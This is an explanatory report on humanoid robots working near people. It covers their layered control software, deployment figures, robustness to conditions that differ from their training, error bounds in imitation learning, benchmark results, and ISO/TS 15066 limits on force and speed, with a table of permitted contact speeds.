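# Humanoid robots working alongside people: who decides what a robot may do when the workplace differs from its training

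## Humanoid robots at work and how they are controlled

A humanoid robot is a mobile robot with arms and a roughly human upper body that moves on legs or wheels through spaces built for people. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body that has compiled robot statistics for three decades, similarly counts a machine as humanoid if it has a human-like appearance and operates autonomously in an environment made for humans, even if it has no legs, according to *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

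Humanoid robots vary in size, strength and how they move. Digit, from the American company Agility Robotics, walks on two legs and has mostly moved totes, the plastic boxes that warehouses use for storage and transport. The newest version, Digit 5, stands 1.81 metres tall, weighs 129 kilograms and can repeatedly lift 22.7 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. AEON, from the robotics division of the Swedish technology group Hexagon, runs on wheels and is smaller, at 1.65 metres and 60 kilograms. It reaches 2.4 metres per second and carries up to 10 kilograms, according to Fakti.bg's *Volvo is training humanoid robots at its plant in Belgium*. Either robot could injure someone by running into them or falling on them.

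Older factory robots share that hazard, but an engineer can usually work out in advance what they will do, because a person programmed their paths. No one can work out a humanoid's behaviour in the same way, because much of it comes from a learned policy, which is control software that a company trains on demonstrations or in simulation to turn sensor readings into movements.

### Why a firm would want one

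Car plants have used fixed robot arms for decades, and Potter acknowledges in *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers* that these arms still do repetitive, stable work better than anything with legs or wheels. They are also faster. According to *New Labor Clocks In*, a City News Service column on Chinese industry, a fixed arm can complete a cycle in as little as 10 seconds, while the Kuavo humanoids at the bearing maker ZhaoFeng take 35 to 40 seconds for a loading job that a skilled worker does in about 15. So companies cannot be buying humanoids for their speed, at least for now.

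Firms usually turn to humanoid robots because their tasks vary. A conventional robot arm is bolted in one place. City News Service gives the example of small and medium-sized manufacturers that frequently switch products, where people still load by hand because a conventional arm cannot adapt directly after a tool change. Conventional arms also cannot handle soft packages. A robot of roughly human size fits a firm's existing aisles, doorways and shelves, so the firm does not have to rebuild them.

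In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, Koetsier (2026) suggested to Arnaud Robert, the president of Hexagon Robotics, that a job that always happens in the same spot calls for ordinary automation. Robert agreed, but said that even a single task can suit a humanoid if it combines handling with travel. At the carmaker BMW, for example, AEON picks up a spoiler at one production line and carries it about a hundred feet to another. More broadly, he hopes for a fleet whose robots move between jobs as demand shifts across the factory. Hexagon has a plan with the parts maker Schaeffler that could eventually reach 1,000 robots.

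Not everyone accepts the business case. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that the research firm Gartner expects wheeled, purpose-built robots to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now. But if Robert is right, a humanoid becomes more commercially valuable as it handles more tasks and places, which also exposes it to more situations that its training never covered. A firm can avoid most of those situations by keeping the robot on one task in one enclosed cell, but a conventional robot arm could do that work faster.

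### The layers of control

A humanoid robot's software usually has layers that differ in how fast they run, how engineers build them, and how thoroughly anyone can check them. For example, a robot might be told to "move the grey totes from this rack to the conveyor".

A planner breaks the instruction into steps (walk to the rack, grasp the nearest grey tote, lift it, turn, walk, set it down) and tracks which step comes next. In a warehouse, the planner may be little more than a fixed sequence that starts when the fleet software sends an order. In newer systems, it is often a model trained on language and images, which can accept instructions that no programmer foresaw.

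A learned policy moves the arms and hands. It takes in camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, outputs the next short stretch of movement, and repeats this with new images several times a second or faster. The policy is a neural network whose numerical weights determine how it turns input into movement. Some companies combine this layer with the planner in a vision-language-action model, a learned policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) notes that the Chinese maker Galbot has developed such models for industrial use, and that several developers now add a component that predicts how the scene will change as the robot acts.

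A balance and movement layer beneath the policy turns the desired motion into motor commands. On a legged robot, this layer runs continuously, typically recalculating hundreds of times a second. When the robot lifts a tote, its weight shifts forward, and the controller must move the hips or make the robot step to compensate. A robot that depends on this layer to stay upright is called dynamically stable, and it may fall if someone cuts its power. Wheels simplify the task, but the layer must still manage speed and steering.

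The safety controller is a separate piece of control equipment with a narrow job. It might, for example, check whether a person has come closer than a set distance and, if so, force the robot into a safe behaviour, overriding the policy. Because its logic is short and fixed, engineers can test it in ways they cannot test a neural network, and hold it to a stated level of reliability. Engineers call a part of the control system a safety function if its failure would raise the risk of injury.

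Agility says Digit 5 has an arrangement of this kind. According to techAU, the robot detects people with learned software and several sensors, signals what it is about to do with lights and sounds, and can respond by going around the person, stopping or sitting down. A separate controller triggers the response when somebody is dangerously close, according to Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde conçu pour travailler*. NVIDIA, the chipmaker whose computers AEON uses, wrote that Hexagon was planning a hardware upgrade for the robot "to enable functional safety for collaborative operation", which suggests that the earlier hardware did not yet support safety functions for work close to people.

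A safety controller can only act on what it measures. If it measures distance, it can keep the robot away from a worker, but it has no information about whether the worker wants the tote left where it is. If the robot makes that judgment at all, it does so in the planner or the learned policy, which are the hardest parts of the system to check.

The layers also let different people control what the robot does. An employer may restrict the jobs the planner accepts, while the installer sets the distance at which the robot must stop. Whoever chose the training examples has shaped the policy, perhaps without thinking of it as setting a rule.

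### How a robot learns a task

Companies train the policy for hands and arms mostly by demonstration, also called imitation learning. An Associated Press report carried by WTOP describes the process at RLWRLD, a South Korean start-up. David Park, who has worked at the Lotte Hotel in Seoul for nine years, folds a banquet napkin with cameras strapped to his head, chest and hands. Engineers convert the footage into machine-readable data. They then repeat the task wearing virtual-reality headsets and motion-tracking gloves, and people the company calls "pilots" use wearable devices to guide test robots through it. The recordings capture details such as the angle of each joint and the force the hand applies.

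The result is a large set of pairs (*o*, *a*), where *o* is what the sensors recorded at one moment and *a* is the movement the demonstrator made next. Training adjusts the policy π, a function from observations to movements, to make the average gap between π(*o*) and *a* over all the recorded pairs as small as possible. The method works well for moments that resemble the recordings. Because π is a function, it also returns a movement for an observation unlike any of them, but no demonstration has shown whether that movement is sensible. The training distribution is the range of situations behind the data, together with how often each occurred.

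Training in simulation suits walking and balance, which a person cannot easily demonstrate to a machine with different legs. Engineers build a virtual copy of the robot in a program that computes weight, contact and friction. The software tries movements, receives a higher score for staying upright and making progress and a lower one for falling, and gradually shifts toward movements that score well. This trial-and-error method is called reinforcement learning. Thousands of virtual robots can practise at once, and their falls damage no hardware. NVIDIA claims that AEON acquired its core movement skills this way in two to three weeks instead of five to six months. NVIDIA sells the tools, so it has an interest in the comparison, but some time saving is plausible. The method's weakness is that the simulation may not match reality, since engineers cannot easily reproduce an oily floor or a flickering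 lamp in a program.

In remote steering, or teleoperation, a robot follows the movements of a person using the same kind of headset, gloves or hand controllers. Companies use it to collect demonstrations. They can also use it at work when a robot gets stuck, so that a remote operator, who may be in another building, can take over or tell the robot what to do next. Mistakes still happen. At RLWRLD's laboratory, a wheeled robot knocked over a dish while engineers were guiding it.

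Remote steering also makes company results harder to interpret, because a count of parts moved does not show how often a person stepped in. Hexagon seems to recognise this, since Koetsier reports that the two measures the company cares about most are cycle time and human intervention.

### How many are at work

Shipments of humanoid robots have grown very quickly, though estimates differ. Sellers reports that the market-research firm IDC estimated worldwide shipments at close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, up 432% on a year earlier. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100.

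The more important disagreement is about where the robots went. IDC put about 70% of them in research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres, and around 30% in real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025. TechNode has more than 70% going to industrial and commercial applications. Different categories probably explain most of the gap. For example, Counterpoint describes a busy rental market in China for robots that perform at events, which can be classed as either commercial or entertainment.

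In Counterpoint's finer breakdown, entertainment, performance, research and data production together accounted for more than 60% of shipments, service and guidance for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and warehousing for 5%. Manufacturing and warehousing together made up roughly 4,000 humanoid robots worldwide in six months. By comparison, firms installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, according to the IFR.

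Even 4,000 may overstate the number that do useful work, since factories may spend the first months training a robot they have bought. The IFR recorded only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, and its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said many of those were not doing productive work. She said carmakers' pilots involved single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants. The research firm Interact Analysis found that about 10% of the more than 20,000 humanoids built in 2025 went into real-world applications, according to Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited*.

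China took about 78% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in IT之家's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%* (2026), but many of the best-documented sites are in the United States and Europe. The account below therefore covers a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the world's humanoids.

### Three meanings of "alongside people"

Companies and newspapers regularly say that humanoids work "alongside" people. This can mean that people share the robot's floor space while it moves, work beside a separated area that the robot has to itself, or stand near it to supervise its training. These arrangements differ greatly in their risks and in the value of their results as evidence. For example, a year without injuries behind a fence is weak evidence of how the robot would behave in an open aisle.

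The longest records of humanoid robots at work come from areas separated from people. Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Agility reported in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Digit moved about 25,000 totes at Schaeffler's facilities with roughly 98% operational accuracy. The Robot Report gives a total of more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer facilities. These are company figures. Clubic states that physical barriers have so far separated Digit from employees, so the hours provide evidence about lifting and carrying but very little about encounters with people.

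The scale is modest too. Sellers notes that 100,000 totes is a small volume for a large distribution centre. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, found that Agility's filing lists net sales of $1.8 million, less than the price of four trials at the $500,000 the company charges for each. GXO will add Digit at two more American sites in 2027, and EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that both will start with Digit 4, the version that has worked behind barriers.

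BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, used Figure 02 robots from the American company Figure AI for 11 months. The robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars before Figure retired them. Sellers describes this deployment, like Digit's, as one task in one controlled area. That is closest to separated work, though "controlled" could mean a fence or just a rule about who may enter.

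People supervise the training of AEON robots at Volvo's plant in Ghent, Belgium. The robots are learning to place components in two fixtures, the frames that hold parts in position for assembly, by imitating employees. Potter says that nothing the robots do at Ghent counts as production yet, although the article's headline describes them as working alongside line workers. Volvo plans a wider pilot for the first half of 2027 and aims to give the robots assigned work on the line from the middle of that year. The tests they still have to pass include moving safely through space shared with people, according to Fakti.bg.

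Hyundai is at a similar stage. It plans to introduce Atlas, the humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its Georgia plant in 2028. The plan led Hyundai's union to warn of an "employment shock". The Korea Times' *China's humanoids go job hunting amid Korea's bets on physical AI* reports that training has already begun at the Georgia campus.

BMW's plant in Leipzig, Germany, is harder to classify. The Star's *Carmaker BMW to trial humanoid robots at German factory* (2026), an AFP report, describes a plan to have employees "working alongside" two AEON robots in a factory that BMW would first scan and digitise in full. Hexagon Robotics announced in June, in *New milestone with BMW Group* (2026), that AEON had begun some production tasks there while still training for others, with deployment in production due by the end of the year. "Alongside" could therefore mean any of the three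 arrangements. Robert told AFP that AEON "has a full awareness of its environment" thanks to its 22 sensors and its cameras. Sensors can detect a person, but how the robot responds depends on the policy and the safety controller.

According to Counterpoint, UBTech, a Chinese maker that sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers, delivered robots in the thousand-unit range in the first half of 2026 and raised its target for its industrial Walker S series to 5,000 for the year. In July it announced a trial on a South Korean car-parts line. Delivery figures do not show whether anyone walks past the robots while they are moving.

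The industry next wants humanoids to share floor space with people. Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called a humanoid built for work close to people a milestone for the industry. Early access should begin in the first half of 2027 and general sales by the end of that year. Agility calls the design "cooperatively safe", but it has no record yet at customers' sites. Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028, most of them in tightly controlled settings.

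### An event nobody trained for

Suppose a robot of this newer kind has carried totes from a rack to a conveyor for six months without trouble. One afternoon a box splits and steel bearings roll across the aisle. A worker kneels to gather them, with her back to the robot and one hand raised. The robot is holding a full tote. Its safety controller detects a person three metres away, which is outside the robot's stopping zone.

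The raised hand may be a signal to stop, or she may be steadying herself against the rack. The robot could wait, go around her across the bearings, or put the tote down in an aisle that someone else may need. The learned policy will output a movement even though no demonstration included a kneeling person or a floor covered in bearings.

Whether the robot may carry out that movement depends on its limits, the conditions an action must meet before the robot may perform it. Agility or another manufacturer could have set a limit during design, and so could the integrator, the firm that installed the robot and assessed the installation's risks. The employer might have its own rule for spills, and a regulator might require one. The worker on the floor knows the most about what is happening but may only be able to tell the robot to stop. A remote operator could step in if the robot signals for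 help and somebody answers in time. The question is which of them has the authority to decide what the robot may do next, and who should have it when none of their rules fits.

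## How a workplace differs from what the robot was trained on

Before the bearings spilled, the robot may have seen little except totes, racks and a clear aisle. The spill is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations a robot was trained on and those it meets at work.

More exactly, let P_train(*s*) be the share of training moments in which the situation was *s*, and P_work(*s*) the share of moments at work. A shift occurs whenever the two shares differ for some *s*. For the kneeling worker, P_train was zero, but a shift can also occur when a situation did appear in training and only its frequency differs at work. Suppose a person crossed the robot's path in one demonstration out of a thousand, while someone crosses every minute at the busy end of a warehouse. The policy may handle crossings badly, even though it was trained on some, because they made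 up very little of its training.

A workplace can differ from the robot's training in more than how often each situation occurs. Even in the same physical situation, the cameras may record something different, a movement may have a different result, or a different movement may be right.

### What can change

Some changes affect only what the robot sees. A lamp fails, someone knocks a camera a few degrees out of line, or a worker comes in wearing an orange jacket. The tote is in its usual place and the right movement is the same, but the different image can cause the policy to produce a different movement.

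Other differences affect how things move. Oil on the floor, a heavier load or a worn joint may not show in the camera image. The policy issues the command that worked in training, but now a foot may slide or a tote may rise too slowly to clear the shelf.

People also make the workplace differ from the training data, partly because they adapt to the robot. Workers who learn that it always stops for them may start cutting in front of it, which no demonstrator did when the robot was new.

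Finally, what the robot should do can change while the scene and the physics stay the same. If a quality inspector puts a batch of parts on hold, the robot should leave the totes on the rack, even though they look the same as they did yesterday.

The bearings example combines all four differences: the floor looks different, it is slippery, a person is kneeling where people don't normally kneel, and moving the tote is no longer the most urgent job.

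### Unfamiliar situations and familiar ones handled badly

A robot may fail at work because the workplace differs from its training, or because its policy is poor at something that appeared many times in training. To tell these causes apart, researchers can run the same task twice from the same starting point, once unchanged and once with a single alteration.

*RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tested GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on simulated household tasks in 80 matched pairs of runs, one under the original lighting and one under mildly changed lighting. The robot succeeded in both runs in 52 pairs and failed in both in 15. It failed only under the changed lighting in 7 pairs and only under the original lighting in 6. In total, it failed 22 times under the changed lighting and 21 times under the original, so the change made almost no difference to the number of failures.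 Someone who saw only the changed-lighting runs might have blamed the lighting for all 22.

Failures at familiar tasks and failures in unfamiliar situations can need different fixes. Software that detects unfamiliar situations may do nothing about a familiar grasp that fails one time in four. Better training on the ordinary task might fix the grasp, but it would not necessarily help the robot handle an unfamiliar situation such as a spill.

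### Why small errors grow

A policy that copies demonstrations can also cause a shift through its own errors. Suppose the robot reaches for a tote and its hand ends up two centimetres too far left. The demonstrator never made that error, so no recording shows how to continue from there. The next movement is therefore less reliable and may carry the hand into positions that resemble the recordings even less.

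Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this leads to a bound on the harm that grows with the square of the task's length. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator's, measured in situations the demonstrator encountered. Let *J* be the expected total cost of a run, with a cost of at most 1 for each step. Then, for a learned policy π and a demonstrator's policy π*,

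*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π*) + *T*²ε.

At each of the *T* steps, the policy has on average a probability ε of leaving the demonstrator's path. In the worst case it never returns, so every remaining step goes wrong, and there are at most *T* of those. Summed over all *T* steps, the expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most *T*²ε.

A policy that acts ten times a second takes *T* = 500 steps in a 50-second task. If its error rate is ε = 0.0001 per step and errors do not compound, the expected number of errors is *T*ε = 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05, or one error in twenty runs. If errors compound, the bound is *T*²ε = 500² × 0.0001 = 25. Doubling the task to 1,000 steps doubles the first figure to 0.1 but quadruples the second to 100.

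The 25 is a rather loose upper bound, because a policy that goes astray halfway through has only 250 steps left to get wrong. Allowing for this lowers the bound to about 12.5. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem whose formula gives about 12 mistakes for the same numbers, so quadratic growth can occur and is not only the result of a cautious proof.

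The errors are also concentrated in a small share of runs, which the average does not show. At this error rate, the policy completes all 500 steps without a mistake in about 95% of runs. A supervisor might watch nineteen flawless runs and then one in which the robot goes badly wrong and does not recover.

A run of *T* steps cannot contain more than *T* mistakes, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound on mistakes as the smaller of *T* and *T*²ε, where ε is the policy's error rate. For 500 steps, the two are equal at ε = 0.002, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee for a policy that matches its demonstrator 99.8% of the time.

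In many physical tasks, small errors do less harm than in the worst case. A gripper that is slightly off may still close around the tote, and the policy may be able to correct itself using new camera images. But robot movements are continuous, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in this setting the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable by itself. Feedback between the system and the imperfect policy causes the instability. The paper also finds that demonstrations with good coverage of the possible states avoid the problem.

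Another remedy is for the policy to carry out a short sequence of movements before it takes new images. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines this alongside broader exploration. The drawback near people is that the robot reacts more slowly. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict 10 or 16 steps ahead but had their robot execute only four before taking new images, to keep it responsive. At ten steps a second, a policy executing all 16 would be unable to react to a worker's hand for 1.6 seconds.

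### What corrections on the robot's own path change

Ross and colleagues proposed a different way to collect data, called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers train a policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it run. The demonstrator then labels the situations the policy actually reached, including the bad ones, with the action he or she would have taken. The engineers add these labeled situations to the data, retrain the policy, and repeat the process.

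The recordings now show how to get back from two centimetres too far left. For a policy whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches by itself, the bound becomes

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π*) + *uT*ε,

where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can always recover at a cost of three steps, the example above gives 3 × 500 × 0.0001 = 0.15, compared with 25 before.

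When a mistake cannot be undone, *u* may be as large as *T*, which makes the bound quadratic again. This is roughly the case when a humanoid loses its balance or drops a tote of glass bottles. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also proves that in the worst case, asking the demonstrator for corrections is no better than plain copying. In practice, corrections probably help most with fumbled grasps and missed placements, which are common and easy to reverse. They also cover only the places where someone collected them, so corrections from a clean laboratory floor do not teach a robot to handle an oily one.

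### Tests in simulation

Researchers mostly measure how departures from training conditions affect a robot's performance in simulation, where they can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Many use LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered those tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. On the unaltered tasks, the models succeeded between 76.5% and 97.6% of the time.

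Changes in geometry reduced success rates the most. The success rate of π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Changes in lighting had much less effect on models that also used a camera on the robot's wrist, since the close-up view changed little. OpenVLA, which had no wrist camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4% when the lighting changed.

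A robot arm bolted in place can start every task from the same pose, with its main camera in the same position. A humanoid that walks to a rack stops in a slightly different place each time, and its head camera moves with it. Changes in starting pose and camera position hurt these models most, so a walking robot would constantly face the conditions it handles worst unless its makers train for them.

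Fei and colleagues also kept the scene the same and changed the instruction, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. The success rate dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task anyway. On one group of tasks, one model did about as well without an instruction as with one. It had apparently learned what usually happens in that scene, which is worrying if a worker can control the robot only by telling it to do something else.

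Newer models do better, though how much better depends on the test. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models on the same altered tasks. The models scored 96.5% to 98.1% on the original tasks and 70.7% to 85.3% after the changes, excluding changes of wording. On average, they succeeded 95% of the time under altered light, but only 58% with a moved camera and 60% with an altered robot. Models that scored higher on the original tasks were not more robust to the changes. If anything, they tended to be less robust, although six models are too few to establish that.

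Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found lower success rates in *LIBERO-MOR*. Their seven models fell from 79–97% to 40–63% across 22 kinds of disturbance. π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded 62.7% of the time in this study and 85.3% in the other. The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues disturbed more of the system. Besides altering images, they added errors to the robot's readings of its own position and delayed its commands, as a worn sensor or a slow network might. Blocking part of the camera's view was the worst disturbance, cutting success rates to about a third of normal on average. Wrong information about the hand's position cut them to 39% of normal, and delayed commands to 48%.

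The studies also disagree about how much rewording an instruction affects performance. Fei and colleagues found that rephrasing did comparatively little harm, and attributed this to models ignoring the instruction. Wang and colleagues tested six models on two sets of rephrasings and found average success of 84% on the set from LIBERO-Plus and 71% on the other. A single figure for robustness to language therefore depends on which rephrasings a company chooses to count.

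Some evidence suggests that simulated results carry over to real machines. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, tested policies in simulation and on physical arms and found that performance under altered conditions was strongly correlated between the two. But these tests measure whether an arm completes a task. They score a run in which the robot knocks over a cup the same as one in which it would have struck a person, and Wang and colleagues warn against using their scores to justify unsupervised physical deployment.

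### Tests with people in the workspace

Song and colleagues tested physical robots with people present, which few studies do. Their HABIT dataset contains 164 hours of demonstrations in which two robot arms fixed at a table work with a person on the other side. They trained the models π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 on about 200 demonstrations for each of six tasks, such as sorting waste beside a person or putting bread in the container that the person points to. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the task, followed the person's lead where required, and did not touch the person or anything the person was holding.

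The researchers then varied the operator. For each task and model, they ran 20 trials with the usual operator in familiar clothes, 20 with the same operator in colours absent from training, and 20 with operators of a different build. π0.5 succeeded in 75.8% of trials under familiar conditions, 65.0% with new clothing and 64.2% with a different build. Most of the additional failures were clumsy grasps and placements, and the robot generally still gave way to people. However, the models followed pointing gestures less reliably when the person had an unfamiliar build.

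An unfamiliar backdrop made almost no difference to π0.5. Its success rate stayed at 65% on waste sorting and fell from 70% to 65% on bread storage, a difference of one trial in 20.

These losses are far smaller than the worst ones in simulation, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately varied clothing and operators during training, so a new jacket differed only modestly from what the models had seen. They also kept the table, the cameras and the arms' starting pose fixed, and changes to these did the most damage in LIBERO-Plus. With only 120 trials per condition, the 10.8-point loss from new clothing has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

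Most of the failures occurred under familiar conditions. π0.5 failed in 24% of trials with nothing changed and in 35% with new clothing. It succeeded only 45% of the time at one ordinary task, dusting a shelf while a person lifted objects out of the way. GR00T N1.6 failed to give way in about 11% of the conflicts it met while sorting waste, even though its training consisted of examples of giving way in that same task.

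Every demonstration had shown one person, so the robot had learned to retreat from one pair of arms but had no example of retreating from two. When two people stood side by side and mostly took turns, the robot, controlled by the π0.5 model, avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time.

### A factory in China

According to City News Service, humanoid robots can achieve success rates above 95% in the laboratory, but when Leju Robotics' Kuavo humanoids first entered the workshop of the bearing maker ZhaoFeng, they could not grip parts steadily. They needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping training on site, during which engineers repeatedly adjusted grip force and the models. The article attributes the problem to oil stains, people moving about and changing light, so the difficulties involved movement as well as appearance.

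Fifteen robots now serve 15 workstations and handle more than ten types of part. Over a year they have completed more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours of running time, with a claimed success rate above 98%. On the article's rough scale, simulation alone brings a model to a score of 30 to 60, recordings from a training ground bring it to about 80, and recordings from the production line bring it to above 98.

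The claim is plausible but has not been independently verified. The article does not give the success rate on the first day, separate the effects of oil, light and people, or specify whether a part counts as a success if a worker had to help. A 98% success rate allows up to 1,200 failures in 60,000 parts, or slightly more than one per hour of running. That may be tolerable when a failure means a dropped bearing ring. The 15,000 rounds also made the robot reliable at only one job in one workshop, which weakens the argument that a humanoid is worth buying because it can move between jobs.

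### Would broader training data close the gap?

Good evidence supports part of the argument that these are early failures, which models will stop making once companies train them on enough varied data. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of the model OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. The table compares its success rates before and after this training with those of π0.5 in the later study.

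| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT before, % (Fei and colleagues) | After varied training, % (Fei and colleagues) | π0.5, % (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 92.8 | 70.6 |
| Robot (starting pose) | 21.7 | 30.3 | 75.1 |
| Wording of instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | 86.0 |
| Light | 92.7 | 94.9 | 96.8 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 95.8 |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 87.1 |
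| Layout of objects | 68.7 | 77.6 | 86.5 |

The extra data nearly solved the problem of the moved camera but did little for the starting pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% on the starting pose, so today's methods can handle it. Its model learns to predict how the scene will change, and it did not need the large-scale robot pretraining that several competitors used. Better training methods can therefore solve problems that more data does not, although *ΔWAM* still reports trouble with changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects.

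Training data that includes people also helps. Song and colleagues first trained π0.5 on a broad selection of their tasks, leaving out waste sorting, and then taught it that task. With 50 demonstrations of waste sorting, it performed as well as a model without the broad training that had 200. A model trained on recordings both with and without people also did better than models trained on either kind alone, whether or not a person was present during testing.

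The shortage of robot data is a practical obstacle. According to City News Service, a general-purpose model needs tens of millions of hours of real robot interaction, but only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. Morgan and colleagues explain that robots recognise more than they can handle because their models learn to see and read from enormous collections of internet data, but learn to move from a much smaller stock of robot recordings. A robot may therefore correctly identify a spilled bearing but be unable to walk among several hundred of them.

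Fei and colleagues tested one model with changes applied in pairs and found that the pairs did more harm than the separate effects predicted. Covering each change separately is therefore not enough, and the number of combinations grows very quickly, since seven factors with ten settings each give ten million.

Rare events are even harder. An event that happens once in 10,000 hours of work would appear about 50 times in the 500,000 hours of existing recordings if they all came from ordinary work, and those examples would be scattered over different robots and sites. Because training minimises average error, 50 examples would barely affect the result. Yet a fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would encounter the event more than once a day.

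Engineers can stage rare events and give them extra weight in training, as Song and colleagues did with near-collisions. In an early version, their operators only paused the arms when a person reached in, and the trained robot often hit people. Once the operators pulled the arms back instead, the robot learned to retreat. This method works for any event that somebody has thought of and can safely act out. An engineer who has read about the bearings can scatter some on a floor and ask a colleague to kneel. It is much harder to stage a worker having a seizure beside the robot or a rack collapsing, and impossible to stage an event that nobody has thought of.

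It would also be difficult to know when the gap had closed. Under familiar conditions, π0.5 gave way in all 92 conflicts that Song and colleagues counted across two tasks, but a policy with a true failure rate of about 3% could plausibly produce the same result. A company would need about 300,000 conflicts without a collision to show with similar confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. It would have to start again if the workplace or the policy changed in a way that could affect the rate.

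More data of the same kind cannot help when what the robot should do changes without any visible sign. Totes on hold, for example, look the same as totes that should move, so a policy that receives the same images and instruction has no basis for treating them differently. Someone has to tell the robot about the hold or stop it from taking that batch.

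## Limits on force, speed and distance

A company that cannot make a learned policy reliable in every situation can still limit how hard the robot may press against a person, how fast it may move and how close it may come. The safety controller can enforce these limits whatever movement the policy produces.

Engineers worked out these limits for robot arms bolted to the floor. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published them in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which supplemented ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years to develop and incorporated most of the specification, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 of the standard is for robot manufacturers and part 2 is for integrators.

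*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions of the standard. The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because safety near people depends on the whole application, including the gripper, the program and whatever the robot is holding. It covers arms mounted on a mobile platform but not the platform's movement. For a humanoid, the standard therefore covers what the arms do at a shelf but not the walk to it. Engineers can still apply the same physics to a walking robot, as the calculations below do.

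### Contact limits

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that ISO/TS 15066 permits a moving robot to touch someone as long as the contact stays below the onset of pain. The specification limits force and pressure for 29 regions of the body. Pressure matters because even a modest force can hurt when an edge concentrates it on a small patch of skin.

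The limits also depend on whether the body part can move away. Engineers call contact transient if a robot bumps someone's arm and the arm recoils, and quasi-static if the robot traps the arm against a table. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), transient limits are twice the quasi-static ones, except at the skull, forehead and face, where the two are equal.

A controller needs to act before a collision, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. They treat the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*, which means that a force limit *F* corresponds to an energy of *F*²/2*k*. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) gives the next step, which assumes that all the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring:

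*F*²/2*k* = ½μ*v*², so *v* = *F*/√(μ*k*).

Here *v* is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, and μ = *m*_R*m*_H/(*m*_R + *m*_H), where *m*_R is the robot's mass and *m*_H is the body part's mass.

The table applies this formula to a 129-kilogram robot, the weight of Digit 5, moving as one rigid mass. The body values come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023), with the chest and hand forces doubled for transient contact.

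| Body region | Force limit, N | Stiffness, N/mm | Mass of body part, kg | Highest contact speed, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.16 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.12 |
| Chest | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.32 |
| Hands and fingers | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.32 |

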